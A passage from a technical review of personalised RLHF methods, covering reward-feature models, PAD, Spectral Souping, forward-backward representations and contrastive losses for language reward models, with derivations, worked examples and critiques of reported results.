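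Several groups have therefore borrowed the linear reward from the successor-feature framework. They assume that everyone judges responses by the same features, such as length or technical detail, and that people differ only in how much they like or dislike each one. Once a model has learned the features, it needs to learn only a few weights for each new user. This works fairly well for rewards, but getting a policy this way is harder.

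### One weight vector per user

The lead author of the 2016 work on successor features also led the work that brought its reward equation to RLHF. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward of user $h$ as

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top w_h$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ features of a prompt and response. They call this a reward-feature model. Its training data are ordinary preference pairs with an anonymous label for the person who made each choice. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

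$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, h) = \sigma\big((\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2))^\top w_h\big)$$

Training adjusts the network $\phi$ and every rater's weight vector together. Nobody has to name the features, and raters don't have to explain their choices.

For a new user, the network stays frozen and only $w_h$ is fitted. Each comparison the user makes gives $d$ feature differences and a yes-or-no label. Fitting $w_h$ to these is logistic regression, which is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A few dozen comparisons can be enough.

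The model keeps the linear reward from successor features but omits the value function. It has no $\psi$, no policy and no sum over future steps, because $\phi$ describes a finished response. Barreto and colleagues suggest passing the fitted $w_h$ to another method that can build a policy for any linear reward.

They also derive a bound on how far the training error can be from the error on the whole population. The bound keeps falling towards zero as raters are added, but with a fixed number of raters it levels off however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a new rater. A developer could not train a reward-feature model this way, because some weight vector can fit a rater's only comparison whatever the features are. But the general lesson, to recruit more people before asking each of them more questions, seems sound.

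In the main experiments, the reward-feature model and an ordinary reward model both started from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open model from Google, and were trained on about 61,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Barreto and colleagues simulated the raters. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and defined each user by whether they like or dislike each property, which gives 8,192 possible users. The model received only the users' choices and had to learn its own features.

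With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 features predicted about 70% of their other choices. A control that refitted only the last layer of the ordinary reward model for each user did no better than the same model without adaptation. The features therefore have to come from data that distinguish between raters, because a linear layer on top of a good reward model is not enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in a prompt.

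These users' preferences are linear by construction, which favors the method. A second experiment removed that advantage by using public reward models as the users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. Each in turn served as the new user and supplied 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both baselines in most cases. The researchers had first dropped every example on which two or fewer of the public reward models disagreed with the majority, so the result applies to contested questions. In a third test, with raters it had already seen, the reward-feature model only tied with an earlier method, variational preference learning, at 61.6% against 61.5%.

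Some direct evidence also suggests that the better rankings improve output. Barreto and colleagues sampled up to 40 responses to each test prompt from two larger Gemma models, then used the personalised and ordinary reward models to select one response each. The synthetic users preferred the personalised selection more often, by a margin that grew with the number of candidates. But selecting among finished responses is a mild form of optimisation, and they did not train a policy against the personalised reward.

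*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) proposes the same architecture and adds a better way to choose questions for new users. After a random first question, the method picks the prompt and pair of responses for which the user's answer should most reduce uncertainty about their weights.

### How a log-ratio becomes a value

*PAD* (personalised alignment at decoding-time) starts from the complete successor-feature equation, $Q^\pi = w_p^\top \psi^\pi$, where $p$ is a user's preference. It compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same token instead of training a network to predict future features. This works because of an identity that also underlies DPO.

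The derivation starts from the token-level solution to the RLHF objective, now with its normalising term $V^*(s)$ written out:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

This term is also the optimal value of the state, with future KL penalties included. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$$

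In text, the next state is certain once the model has chosen a token, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the immediate reward plus $V^*(s_{t+1})$. This yields the identity that Rafailov and colleagues state for the token-level process:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

If the reward comes only at the end, $r$ is zero for every earlier token and the log-ratio is simply the change in value that the token brings about. Adding up these changes, all the intermediate values cancel:

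$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_1) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_1)$$

Suppose the prompt has a value of 0.2, the text has a value of 0.5 after one token and 0.4 after two, and the third token ends the response with a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. The first two add up to 0.2, which is the value after two tokens minus the value of the prompt. All three add up to 0.8, which is the reward minus the value of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share this prompt value, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss compares them. This is why training on whole-response preferences can teach a model the value of each token.

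The sum would not hold in a stochastic environment. $Q^*$ would then contain the average of $V^*$ over all possible next states, so the log-ratios would miss how far the value of the state actually reached differs from that average. This problem affects a robot whose gripper sometimes slips, but not a language model, because appending a token to a text has only one possible result.

PAD relies on the sum mainly during training. At decoding time it only has to compare candidates for the next token, and a single log-ratio is enough for that, since $Q^* - V^*$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio in any environment. It takes the ten most probable next tokens and chooses the one with the highest score

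$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid s_t) + \beta\, w_p^\top \log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the model that writes the text, $\hat\pi_\theta$ is a tuned model and $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before tuning. The hats mark vectors, so each token gets several log-ratios, which $w_p$ weights. A language model normally gives one probability per token, and the paper is vague about how its network produces a vector of them.

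### Values do not add up the way rewards do

PAD's use of the weights has a more serious weakness. Successor features are specific to one policy, but PAD needs the value of each user's best policy, and that policy changes with $w$.

Suppose a user cares equally about accuracy and humour, and the KL penalty is negligible. After token A, the model can finish with either an accurate but dry text or a funny but false one. After token B, it can only finish with a text that scores 0.7 for both accuracy and humour.

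| First token | Best value for accuracy alone | Best value for humour alone | Average of the two | True value for this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The user would prefer token B, but the average favours A because each value in it is calculated as if the model will pursue only one goal afterwards. A reward-feature model would avoid this error, since it would score the three finished texts at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7.

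The original framework handled this with generalised policy improvement. *PAD* states a version of its guarantee, with the length of the response in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. But *PAD*'s decoding rule uses a single tuned model and takes no maximum over policies, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the method the paper tests.

### What PAD achieved

The tuned model started from Llama-3-8B and was trained in two stages. The first stage set all the weights to 1 and trained the network on preference pairs. The second stage froze the network and trained a small extra layer to produce $w_p$ from a description of the user's preference. A new user therefore supplies a phrase such as "expert and comprehensive" instead of comparing responses.

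In the main test, PAD steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to be helpful, harmless or humorous. GPT-4 judged the results against those from the same model without steering.

| Method | Win rate, one goal at a time | Win rate, three goals at once |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 84% | 78% |
| Stating the preference in the prompt | 78% | 76% |
| MetaAligner, which rewrites responses with a second model | 77% | 71% |
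| Personalised soups, which average the parameters of separately trained models | – | 81% |

PAD also raised the average score across three reward models from 0.32 to 1.28, but more than four fifths of that rise came from humour, on which the unsteered model had scored badly. On a second set of prompts, PAD won 80% of comparisons with one goal and 69% with three, where MetaAligner won 72%. PAD also beat prompting and MetaAligner on eight combinations involving goals absent from its training, such as expertise and creativity. SF-GEN did not test this kind of generalisation.

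PAD works, but its lead over a plain instruction is modest and it takes two to three times as long to generate text. It is unclear how much the weights contribute, because the researchers represented preferences by putting a description in front of the instruction, and a tuned model can respond to those words without $w_p$. The experiments do not include a version of PAD with all weights fixed at 1, which would have isolated the weights' effect.

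Log-ratios also have a disadvantage compared with the learned features of a reward-feature model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratio rewards with rewards computed by a linear layer on the same network's hidden representation. They trained both on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The log-ratio rewards were usually less accurate on ordinary test data and on paraphrased or translated responses, but they were as accurate or more accurate on mathematics and code, which were new to both.

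The cause is that raising a linear reward for one response also raises it for other responses with similar hidden representations. Raising a log-ratio reward makes particular tokens more probable, so the reward of a paraphrase that uses other tokens may stay the same or even fall. Razin and colleagues also ruled out another explanation, that a log-ratio reward is harder to learn because the model must be able to write good responses to recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. It was right 99% of the time on new graphs but could not produce a single correct route.

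These experiments ranked whole responses, so they don't show that PAD's token-by-token choices have the same problem. But they do show that a log-ratio can perform worse than the representation it replaces.

### A basis of policies

*Spectral Souping*, which came out in May 2026 from Google DeepMind and Google Research, with Barreto again among its authors, makes the boldest claim of the three. According to Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, an ordinary language model already contains a universal representation from which one can read off the optimal Q-function for any user. Let $h(s,a)$ be the reference model's hidden representation after it has read the text $s$ and the token $a$. Their central lemma says that for every reward there is a fixed vector $\nu$ such that

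$$Q^*(s,a) = h(s,a)^\top \nu \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

The vector $\nu$ depends on the reward, the KL penalty and the reference model. If the lemma is true, all users' Q-functions lie in a space with only as many dimensions as $h$, and a limited set of trained policies could span the part that matters.

The first of the lemma's two assumptions is that any reward is a linear function of $h$. This can't be literally true, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion different two-token texts and a reward could give each one an unrelated score, whereas a linear function of $h$ has only as many adjustable numbers as $h$ has entries, typically a few thousand. The assumption might still hold for the rewards that people actually have. The failed control in the reward-feature experiments, where refitting the last layer achieved nothing, is discouraging, although it used features from a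 tuned reward model and only ten comparisons per user. A reward that arrives only at the end of a text causes the same problem for a linear function as it did in SF-GEN. One can spread such a reward over earlier tokens without changing the best policy, but Chow and colleagues don't show that the result would be linear.

The second assumption is that the future of a text depends only on its last $L$ tokens. Chow and colleagues justify it by the limited context window of a language model. If $L$ is as long as the window, the assumption is harmless for any conversation that fits inside, but it also simplifies nothing. If $L$ is small, the assumption is false, since an instruction to answer in French affects every later token, and a response can only be judged against its question.

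Even with both assumptions, the proof has a gap. The optimal value is the logarithm of an average of exponentials over possible continuations, and the proof treats this average as a single exponential of a linear function, which in general it isn't. For example, suppose the reference model is one token from the end of a text and chooses between a good ending with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The difference between the two logits, $z$, is a linear function of $h$. With $\beta = 1$, the value is 0.03 at $z = -4$, 0.62 at $z = 0$, 0.99 at $z = 4$ and practically 1 at $z = 8$, whereas a linear function of $z$ would rise by the same amount at each step. Some other component of the representation may track the value directly, and a good language model might well learn one, but neither assumption guarantees this, so the lemma is better read as a hypothesis about large language models than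 as a theorem.

### Mixing the policies

The method itself doesn't depend on the proof. In an offline phase, Chow and colleagues train $K$ specialised policies from the same reference model, each with a DPO-style loss on preference pairs that reflect one taste. By the log-ratio identity, each policy encodes its own Q-function. For a new user, they add the policies' logits to those of the reference model:

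$$\mathrm{logit}_\lambda = \Big(1 - \sum_k \lambda_k\Big)\, \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_k \lambda_k\, \mathrm{logit}_k$$

A second version draws tokens from the reference model and uses the same weights to accept or reject them. It performs about as well, but rejects many tokens when the user's ideal policy is far from the reference.

The weights $\lambda_k$ come from the user's comparisons. Each of the $K$ policies gives each response a total log-ratio, $R_k$, and the weights minimise

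$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k \big(R_k(y_w) - R_k(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The $R_k$ are already fixed numbers, so fitting the weights is logistic regression with $K$ inputs. Adapting a reward-feature model uses the same regression, but here the features are log-ratios. The advantage is that the fitted weights directly define a policy.

The example with tokens A and B applies here too. Policies specialised in accuracy and in humour both prefer A, so every mixture of them with positive weights also prefers A, even if the weights are fitted to comparisons from a user with balanced taste who prefers B. Adding a third policy trained on the balanced taste would fix this, which is one reason to have many base policies.

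Chow and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 3 models of up to 4 billion parameters on three tasks. All the users were stand-ins.

| Task | Base policies | New users | Share of per-user RLHF's performance | Sharp drop below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking UltraFeedback responses on which preferences conflict | 30 | Public reward models | 83% | 7 policies |
| Writing prompts for an image generator over five turns | 32 | Learned models of user satisfaction | 88% | 5 policies |
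| Coaching people about sleep over ten turns | 15 | Gemini 1.5 Flash with scoring rubrics | 72% | 13 policies |

Per-user RLHF trains on each user's own feedback, so Chow and colleagues treat it as a practical upper limit. Getting most of the way there by fitting 15 to 32 numbers is a useful result. But the percentages are hard to interpret without the unadapted reference model's performance on the same scale. If the score were ranking accuracy and per-user RLHF reached 80%, random guessing would achieve 63% of the limit. The sample is also small, with five users per task, or eight for UltraFeedback according to the appendix.

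The last column comes from removing base policies at random. Sleep coaching needed 13 of its 15 policies, which suggests that the original set was barely large enough. For UltraFeedback, the labels for all 30 base policies came from weighted sums of four scores, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. If Q-functions combined as rewards do, four policies would span the set, but performance dropped with fewer than seven. Noise in training the policies may explain part of the difference. The 4-billion-parameter model lost performance more gradually than the smaller ones.

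Spectral Souping beat personalised soups, PAD and PAD-SF on these tasks. PAD-SF is a variant of PAD that stays closer to successor features by using a learned $K$-dimensional score to reweight the next-token probabilities. It was less stable and performed worse. Chow and colleagues show this in plots of their own implementation and give no figures for the gap in the text, so it is weak evidence against successor features, although their group includes the person best placed to make them work.

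None of this tests the lemma, which concerns the reference model's own final representation. A test would train only the output layer. Chow and colleagues instead attached small trainable matrices to all the intermediate layers, so each specialised policy could change the representation. They describe this as discovering the best representation inside the model, but it means that good results don't show that the original representation was sufficient.

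The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than Chow and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they say that the mixed policy gets arbitrarily close to one trained for the user. They later acknowledge that their performance bound is not tight and stays above zero even when the base policies span everything the user's policy needs. The remaining terms measure the mismatch between the mixture weights and the user's true reward weights, and penalise negative mixture weights.

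### Universal representations in control

Control researchers have pursued a similar goal through forward-backward representations. The aim is to train an agent without any reward and then obtain a good policy for whatever reward comes along. The method starts from the successor measure $M^\pi$, which extends Dayan's successor representation to pairs of states and actions, and approximates it by a product of two learned vectors:

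$$\frac{M^{\pi_z}(s_f,a_f \mid s,a)}{\rho(s_f,a_f)} \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s_f,a_f)$$

The backward vector $B$ describes a future state and action, and the forward vector $F$ describes where the agent is heading from its current state. The distribution $\rho$ is how often each state-action pair appears in the data, and $z$ selects one of many policies. Given a reward, the agent averages $B$ over its data, weighted by reward, to get a vector $z_r$. It then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. Adapting to a new task requires computing one average, much as adapting to a new user requires fitting one regression.

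*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, which means infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer dimensions, the predicted Q-values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

Training is also a problem because $F$ has to describe the future under a policy that $F$ itself defines. The target therefore shifts with every update, and the standard convergence proof does not cover this circularity. In a test environment with only three states and three actions, the method had not reached the correct representation after 100,000 training steps.

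Zheng and colleagues removed the circularity by learning $F$ and $B$ for a single fixed policy, the one that had collected the data. The agent then chooses the action that looks best, assuming it will follow that policy afterwards. In the three-state environment, this version converged to its own target within 40,000 steps. On ten groups of simulated control tasks, it improved performance without further training by an average of 24%, according to the abstract. The body of the paper gives a factor of 1.4, which matches the average of the ratios in its results table. The simplified method was best or nearly best among seven methods in five of the ten groups, and the original method did better than it in two.

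The dimension limit is worse for text, where every possible passage is a separate state. Spectral Souping avoids this limit only through its first assumption, which restricts it to rewards that the reference model's features can already express. Its representation is therefore universal only for those rewards, and whether they include most human preferences is an empirical question.

The fixed-policy remedy also has a counterpart for language models, since SF-GEN computed all its values for the unsteered model. Values under one fixed policy add up correctly. If the unsteered model chooses each of the two endings after token A half the time, A is worth 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for humour, and the user who wants both correctly gets token B. But a user who cares only about accuracy also gets B, although A followed by the accurate ending would have been better. A version of Spectral Souping that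 mixed the reference model's own values would show which of these errors does more harm in practice, but Spectral Souping does not report this obvious baseline.

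## Temporal contrastive losses in reward models

The forward-backward method uses a product of two vectors to estimate by what factor an action raises the chance of reaching a particular state later. Contrastive RL estimates the logarithm of that factor by training a classifier, which avoids the moving targets of temporal-difference learning. It has worked well in simulated control since 2022. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, added a similar loss to a language reward model. The reward model improved a good deal, and a policy trained against it improved a little. But the researchers also changed how they chose examples for the loss, and that change probably explains most of the gain.

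### Telling a real future from a random one

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that have to reach a goal state $g$, such as a puck lying at a marked spot. Their reward is the probability of being at the goal one step later, scaled by a constant:

$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, p(s' = g \mid s,a)$$

With this reward, the Q-function is the probability $p(g \mid s,a)$ that the agent will be at $g$ at a random future time, where a time $k$ steps later is $\gamma^k$ times as likely to be drawn. Any method that estimates this probability also estimates the Q-function.

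Estimating it directly is hard when states are camera images, because the model would have to put a probability on every possible image. Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier instead. They take a state and action from stored experience, a positive goal $g^+$ from later on the same trajectory, and a negative goal $g^-$ from a random one. A critic $f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$ scores each combination, and training minimises

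$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,g^+)\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\big)$$

A given $g$ turns up as a positive with probability $p(g \mid s,a)$ and as a negative with probability $p(g)$, its overall frequency in the data. The best possible guess that it is a real future is therefore $p(g \mid s,a) / \big(p(g \mid s,a) + p(g)\big)$. Setting $\sigma(f)$ equal to this gives

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \log Q_g(s,a) - \log p(g)$$

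The last term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. Suppose the puck is at the marked spot in 3% of all stored futures, in 30% of those that follow a push to the left, and in 1% of those that follow a push to the right. The critic should give the left push a score of $\log 10$, or 2.3, and the right push $\log \tfrac{1}{3}$, or −1.1. The negatives have to be random because the last term would not cancel if their distribution depended on the action.

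The stored experience comes from an agent pursuing many goals, so the critic estimates the chance of reaching $g$ under that mixture of behaviour. Like the fixed-policy values in the previous section, this estimate can undervalue an action that leads to $g$ only if the agent acts better afterwards. To address this, the agent collects new data with its improved policy and trains again.

CURL added a contrastive loss to an existing RL algorithm, whereas contrastive RL uses the loss to train the value function itself. On every image-based task in the comparison, contrastive RL beat a conventional goal-reaching agent with CURL's loss added. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested it on recorded data from a simulated four-legged robot in six maze tasks, and it beat all earlier methods on five of them. On the two tasks in the largest maze, it succeeded 49% and 54% of the time, against 40% and 48%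 for the best competitor, although that competitor did not relabel the data with the goals the robot had actually reached.

The method also scales unusually well. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained it with networks of up to 1,024 layers, compared with the usual two to five in this field. Going from 4 layers to up to 64 multiplied scores by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks and by more than 50 on some simulated humanoid tasks. These gains are so large partly because the small networks did so badly. With 4 layers, the humanoid falls over or throws itself at the goal, while with 16 it walks there. Still, the deep version beat five other goal-reaching methods on eight of ten tasks. Control researchers continue to build on the approach, and *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) extends it to sequences of actions.

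Random negatives can teach a network to recognise context instead of progress, a weakness that matters for text. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, applied the standard loss to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze. Every level has its own walls, and a random negative nearly always comes from another level, so the network could tell real futures from random ones by comparing walls. Its representations identified the maze but captured very little about progress towards the solution. Ziarko and colleagues fixed this by drawing several pairs from each trajectory, so that some negatives come from the same maze at a different time. Their method outperformed existing ones on four of five kinds of puzzle.

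The same problem is extreme in text because every state contains the whole prompt. If one solution is about doughnuts and a random negative is about trains, a critic can distinguish them by topic without learning any arithmetic.

### A contrastive loss for a reward model

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, by Vaskar Nath and colleagues at Scale AI, is the most direct attempt to bring contrastive RL to language. In their main experiments, which are on mathematics, they started from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model that solves problems by writing Python. They trained it as a reward model on 257,584 pairs of solutions written by another model, Mixtral. The preferred solution in each pair is the one with the correct final answer, and the other has a wrong answer.

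The training loss adds a contrastive term to the usual Bradley-Terry loss on whole responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_C, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Let $h_t$ be the network's last hidden state at token $t$. It depends on the prompt and all the text up to that token, so it represents both a state and the action just taken. For the positive pair, Nath and colleagues pick two random tokens $i < j$ from the preferred response. For the negative pair, they pick a random token $m$ from the preferred response and a random token $n$ from the dispreferred one. With the sign arranged for minimisation, the contrastive term is

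$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(\cos(h^w_i, h^w_j)\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(\cos(h^w_m, h^l_n))\big)$$

where $w$ marks the preferred response, $l$ the dispreferred one, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If a problem calls for subtraction, the loss pulls an early token of the correct solution towards the later word "subtract" and pushes it away from "add" in the wrong one.

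After training, any token gets a Q-value from its similarity to a goal vector:

$$Q_t = \cos(h_t, h_g)$$

For mathematics, $h_g$ is the average of the final-token representations of all preferred solutions in the training set, so the goal has changed from a particular state to something like "a typical correct solution".

These Q-values can rank texts, but they are not the log-probabilities in the original theory. An exact critic must be able to output any number, because a goal may be a thousand times more likely after one action than in general. A cosine is always between -1 and 1, so this critic can only represent ratios between about 0.37 and 2.7.

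Most of the results compare the new reward model with an ordinary one that had the same starting point and trained on the same preference pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, so random scoring would give 0.5. GSM8k contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. Both reward models trained on solutions to problems from these two datasets, but not from the other five.

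| Measure | Test set | Ordinary reward model | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | GSM8k | 0.805 | 0.852 |
| AUROC | MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 |
| AUROC | Average of five other maths sets | 0.797 | 0.835 |
| Accuracy at picking the preferred reply | Helpful-Harmless | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy of the top-scoring solution out of 50 | GSM8k | 80.8% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy of the top-scoring solution out of 50 | MATH | 43.8% | 51.7% |
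| Accuracy of the policy after PPO | GSM8k | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy of the policy after PPO | MATH | 43.4% | 45.1% |

AUROC rises substantially, by about 0.05 on GSM8k, 0.09 on MATH and 0.04 on the other sets. The gains also appear when the reward model is given only part of a solution. The Helpful-Harmless result, a gain of 2.3 points, comes from a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a public set of conversations in which annotators chose the better reply. It suggests that the method isn't limited to mathematics. But the ordinary reward model was weak on MATH. The solution it scored highest out of 50 was right 43.8% of the time, hardly better than the 43.6% that the CodeLlama model achieves with a single solution, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step.

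The Q-values improved majority voting, in which a model solves each problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. Voting over 50 solutions got 55.6% of MATH problems right. When Nath and colleagues discarded every solution in which any token had a negative Q-value, about two thirds of the solutions, accuracy rose to 59.6%. On GSM8k it rose from 84.8% to 86.0%. Stopping each solution at its first token with a negative Q-value would reduce the number of generated tokens by 56% on MATH and 26% on GSM8k.

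Voting among the five solutions with the highest reward scores does just as well, with 59.7% on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8k. The Q-values and reward scores also had a correlation of over 0.98 on partial GSM8k solutions, so the Q-values seem to contain little information that the scores don't. The filter's main advantage is that it can stop a bad solution early.

Nath and colleagues also used Q-values to steer Llama 3's output, with the average of 20 highly rated responses as the goal. GPT-4 rated the steered response more helpful than the baseline's in 54.8% of comparisons. The abstract's "9.6%" improvement in helpfulness is the difference between 54.8% and the baseline's 45.2%.

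### A better reward model and a slightly better policy

The last two rows of the table show the results of using the reward models to train a policy. Across all seven maths sets, weighted by size, the contrastive reward model gave an average gain of 1.7 points. That gain isn't directly comparable with a gain in AUROC, but it is in the same units as the gain from selecting the best of 50 solutions. The contrastive model's advantage was smaller after PPO than in selection, at 1.7 points versus 7.9 on MATH and 1.2 versus 3.8 on GSM8k.

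Nath and colleagues suggest that the cause was off-policy preference data, meaning data from a model (Mixtral) other than the one being trained (CodeLlama). This probably matters somewhat, but it can't be the main reason, because the reward model did well on the AUROC and best-of-50 tests, whose solutions also came from CodeLlama. The mismatch could have hurt PPO more than those tests only if the policy had moved a long way during training, which Nath and colleagues consider unlikely at the low learning rates typical of RLHF.

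A more likely reason is that PPO made little use of the reward model. Picking the best of 50 solutions relies entirely on its scores, whereas PPO made a single pass over about 50,000 problems, with a small learning rate and a KL penalty. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on a large set of solutions to the same kinds of problem, and PPO with the ordinary reward model slightly lowered its accuracy on MATH. In a run of five passes, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model reached 80.5% on GSM8k and 45.3% on MATH by the third pass, about what the contrastive one had achieved after a single pass in the main experiment. The contrastive policy also improved with more passes and stayed ahead, but its lead on MATH fell from 2.3 points to 1.3, so part of the gain may be faster learning.

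PPO also received only the score of the finished solution. It learned its own value function separately, so the Q-values, the part of the method that most resembles control, had no direct role in training the policy. Nath and colleagues leave that use of the Q-values to future work. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) addresses a similar loss of information by using the reward model's hidden states, as well as its score, to estimate how much better one response is than another.

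The gain was larger on the five sets that had not supplied training problems. Unweighted average accuracy on these sets rose from 75.3% to 77.6% after PPO with the contrastive reward model, but fell to 74.9% after PPO with the ordinary one and to 73.7% after DPO. On GSM8k and MATH, DPO came within half a point of PPO with the contrastive model. The strongest argument for the contrastive loss is therefore that it helps a policy generalise to new kinds of problem, although the largest gain, of 5 points, was on one small set of algebra problems.

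The result is now dated. Leading models have long since solved nearly all of MATH, and developers who train on problems with known answers usually check the model's answers with a program instead of a reward model. The method would be more useful for qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness, but Nath and colleagues didn't use RL to train a policy on those.

### Time or labels?

Contrastive RL needs no rewards or labels, only the order in which states occurred. The Scale AI loss also uses the order of tokens within the preferred response, but it takes its negatives from a response labelled worse. Any benefit could therefore come entirely from spreading the label of a whole response over its tokens.

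The loss is lowest when every positive pair has a cosine of 1 and every negative pair a cosine of −1. A network can approach this minimum without representing time at all, by giving all tokens of preferred responses one direction and all tokens of dispreferred responses the opposite direction. It can't reach the minimum exactly, because the opening of a solution rarely shows whether the answer will be right. The best it can do is make the direction reflect how likely the text so far is to end well. The result is a value function, but it is learned by predicting labels from unfinished text, much as SF-GEN learned to predict the features of an ending.

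The appendices contain several variants of the loss that help to decide between the two explanations.

| How the loss picks its examples | AUROC, GSM8k | AUROC, MATH | AUROC, average of five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
| Main method | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Goals averaged over the training batch | 0.835 | 0.707 | 0.818 |
| Goals from random responses | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 |
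| Goal from the last tenth of the response | 0.841 | 0.696 | 0.789 |
| Both tokens from the last tenth | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.828 |

The most informative variant averages over the batch. It replaces the later token with an average over the preferred responses to 64 different problems, and the negative with an average over the dispreferred ones. This removes almost all of the connection between a token and its own future but keeps the preference labels. This variant kept all of the gain on MATH and about two thirds of the average gain over the seven sets.

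When goals came from random responses, the gain disappeared, and results on the other five sets were worse than with no contrastive loss. This variant most resembles the loss used in control, and its failure is consistent with the gain coming from the labels. It is also consistent with the Sokoban explanation, since a random response usually answers a different prompt. Nath and colleagues describe the variant once as drawing only the negatives at random and once as drawing both goals at random. If both were random, the loss would provide no training signal, and the variant's failure would not be evidence about random negatives.

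Sampling both tokens from the last tenth of the response raised AUROC on MATH only to 0.643. Applying the loss to earlier tokens therefore seems to help with long, difficult solutions. The numbers are noisy, though. Nath and colleagues report a single random seed for training the reward models, and on one of the five other sets the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 depending on which positions the loss sampled.

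A cleaner test, which the appendices don't include, would draw the negatives from a second correct solution to the same problem. The critic then couldn't use the prompt or the label to pick them out, so any gain would have to come from temporal information. The existing data allowed this, since it had about 20 pairs per problem and no correct solution appeared twice. The appendices also omit the opposite test, which would drop the contrastive loss and train a plain classifier to predict, at every token, whether the response is the preferred one. If the classifier matched the main method, the contrastive form would be unnecessary.

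A critic trained only on temporal relationships between states would have another difficulty with text. A robot can reach the same place by different routes, so the critic has to learn whether an action leads there. In the token-level process, one text can lead to another only if the second begins with the first. The critic could therefore make perfect predictions by checking whether the prefixes match, without learning anything about good reasoning.

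Newer work on contrastive losses in post-training still uses labels but no longer uses time. *CLIPO* (2026) applies a contrastive loss to the policy itself during RL on problems with checkable answers. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem, represents each as one vector, and pulls the correct ones together and away from the incorrect ones. The loss also serves as an additional reward. Because each solution gets a single vector, the method doesn't use the order of events within a solution.

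### Contrasting answers instead of representations

If the benefit comes from judging unfinished text, researchers can also try to get those judgements without shaping any representation. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and is trained on a label for each step. The usual automatic method, Monte Carlo labelling, has a model finish the solution several times from that step and counts how often it gets the right answer. This works but requires generating a lot of text.

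Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid generating these continuations. They ask how much a step changes the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer, and subtract the average change for $M$ wrong answers. For a question $q$, a step $s_i$, the correct answer $A$ and wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$, the label is

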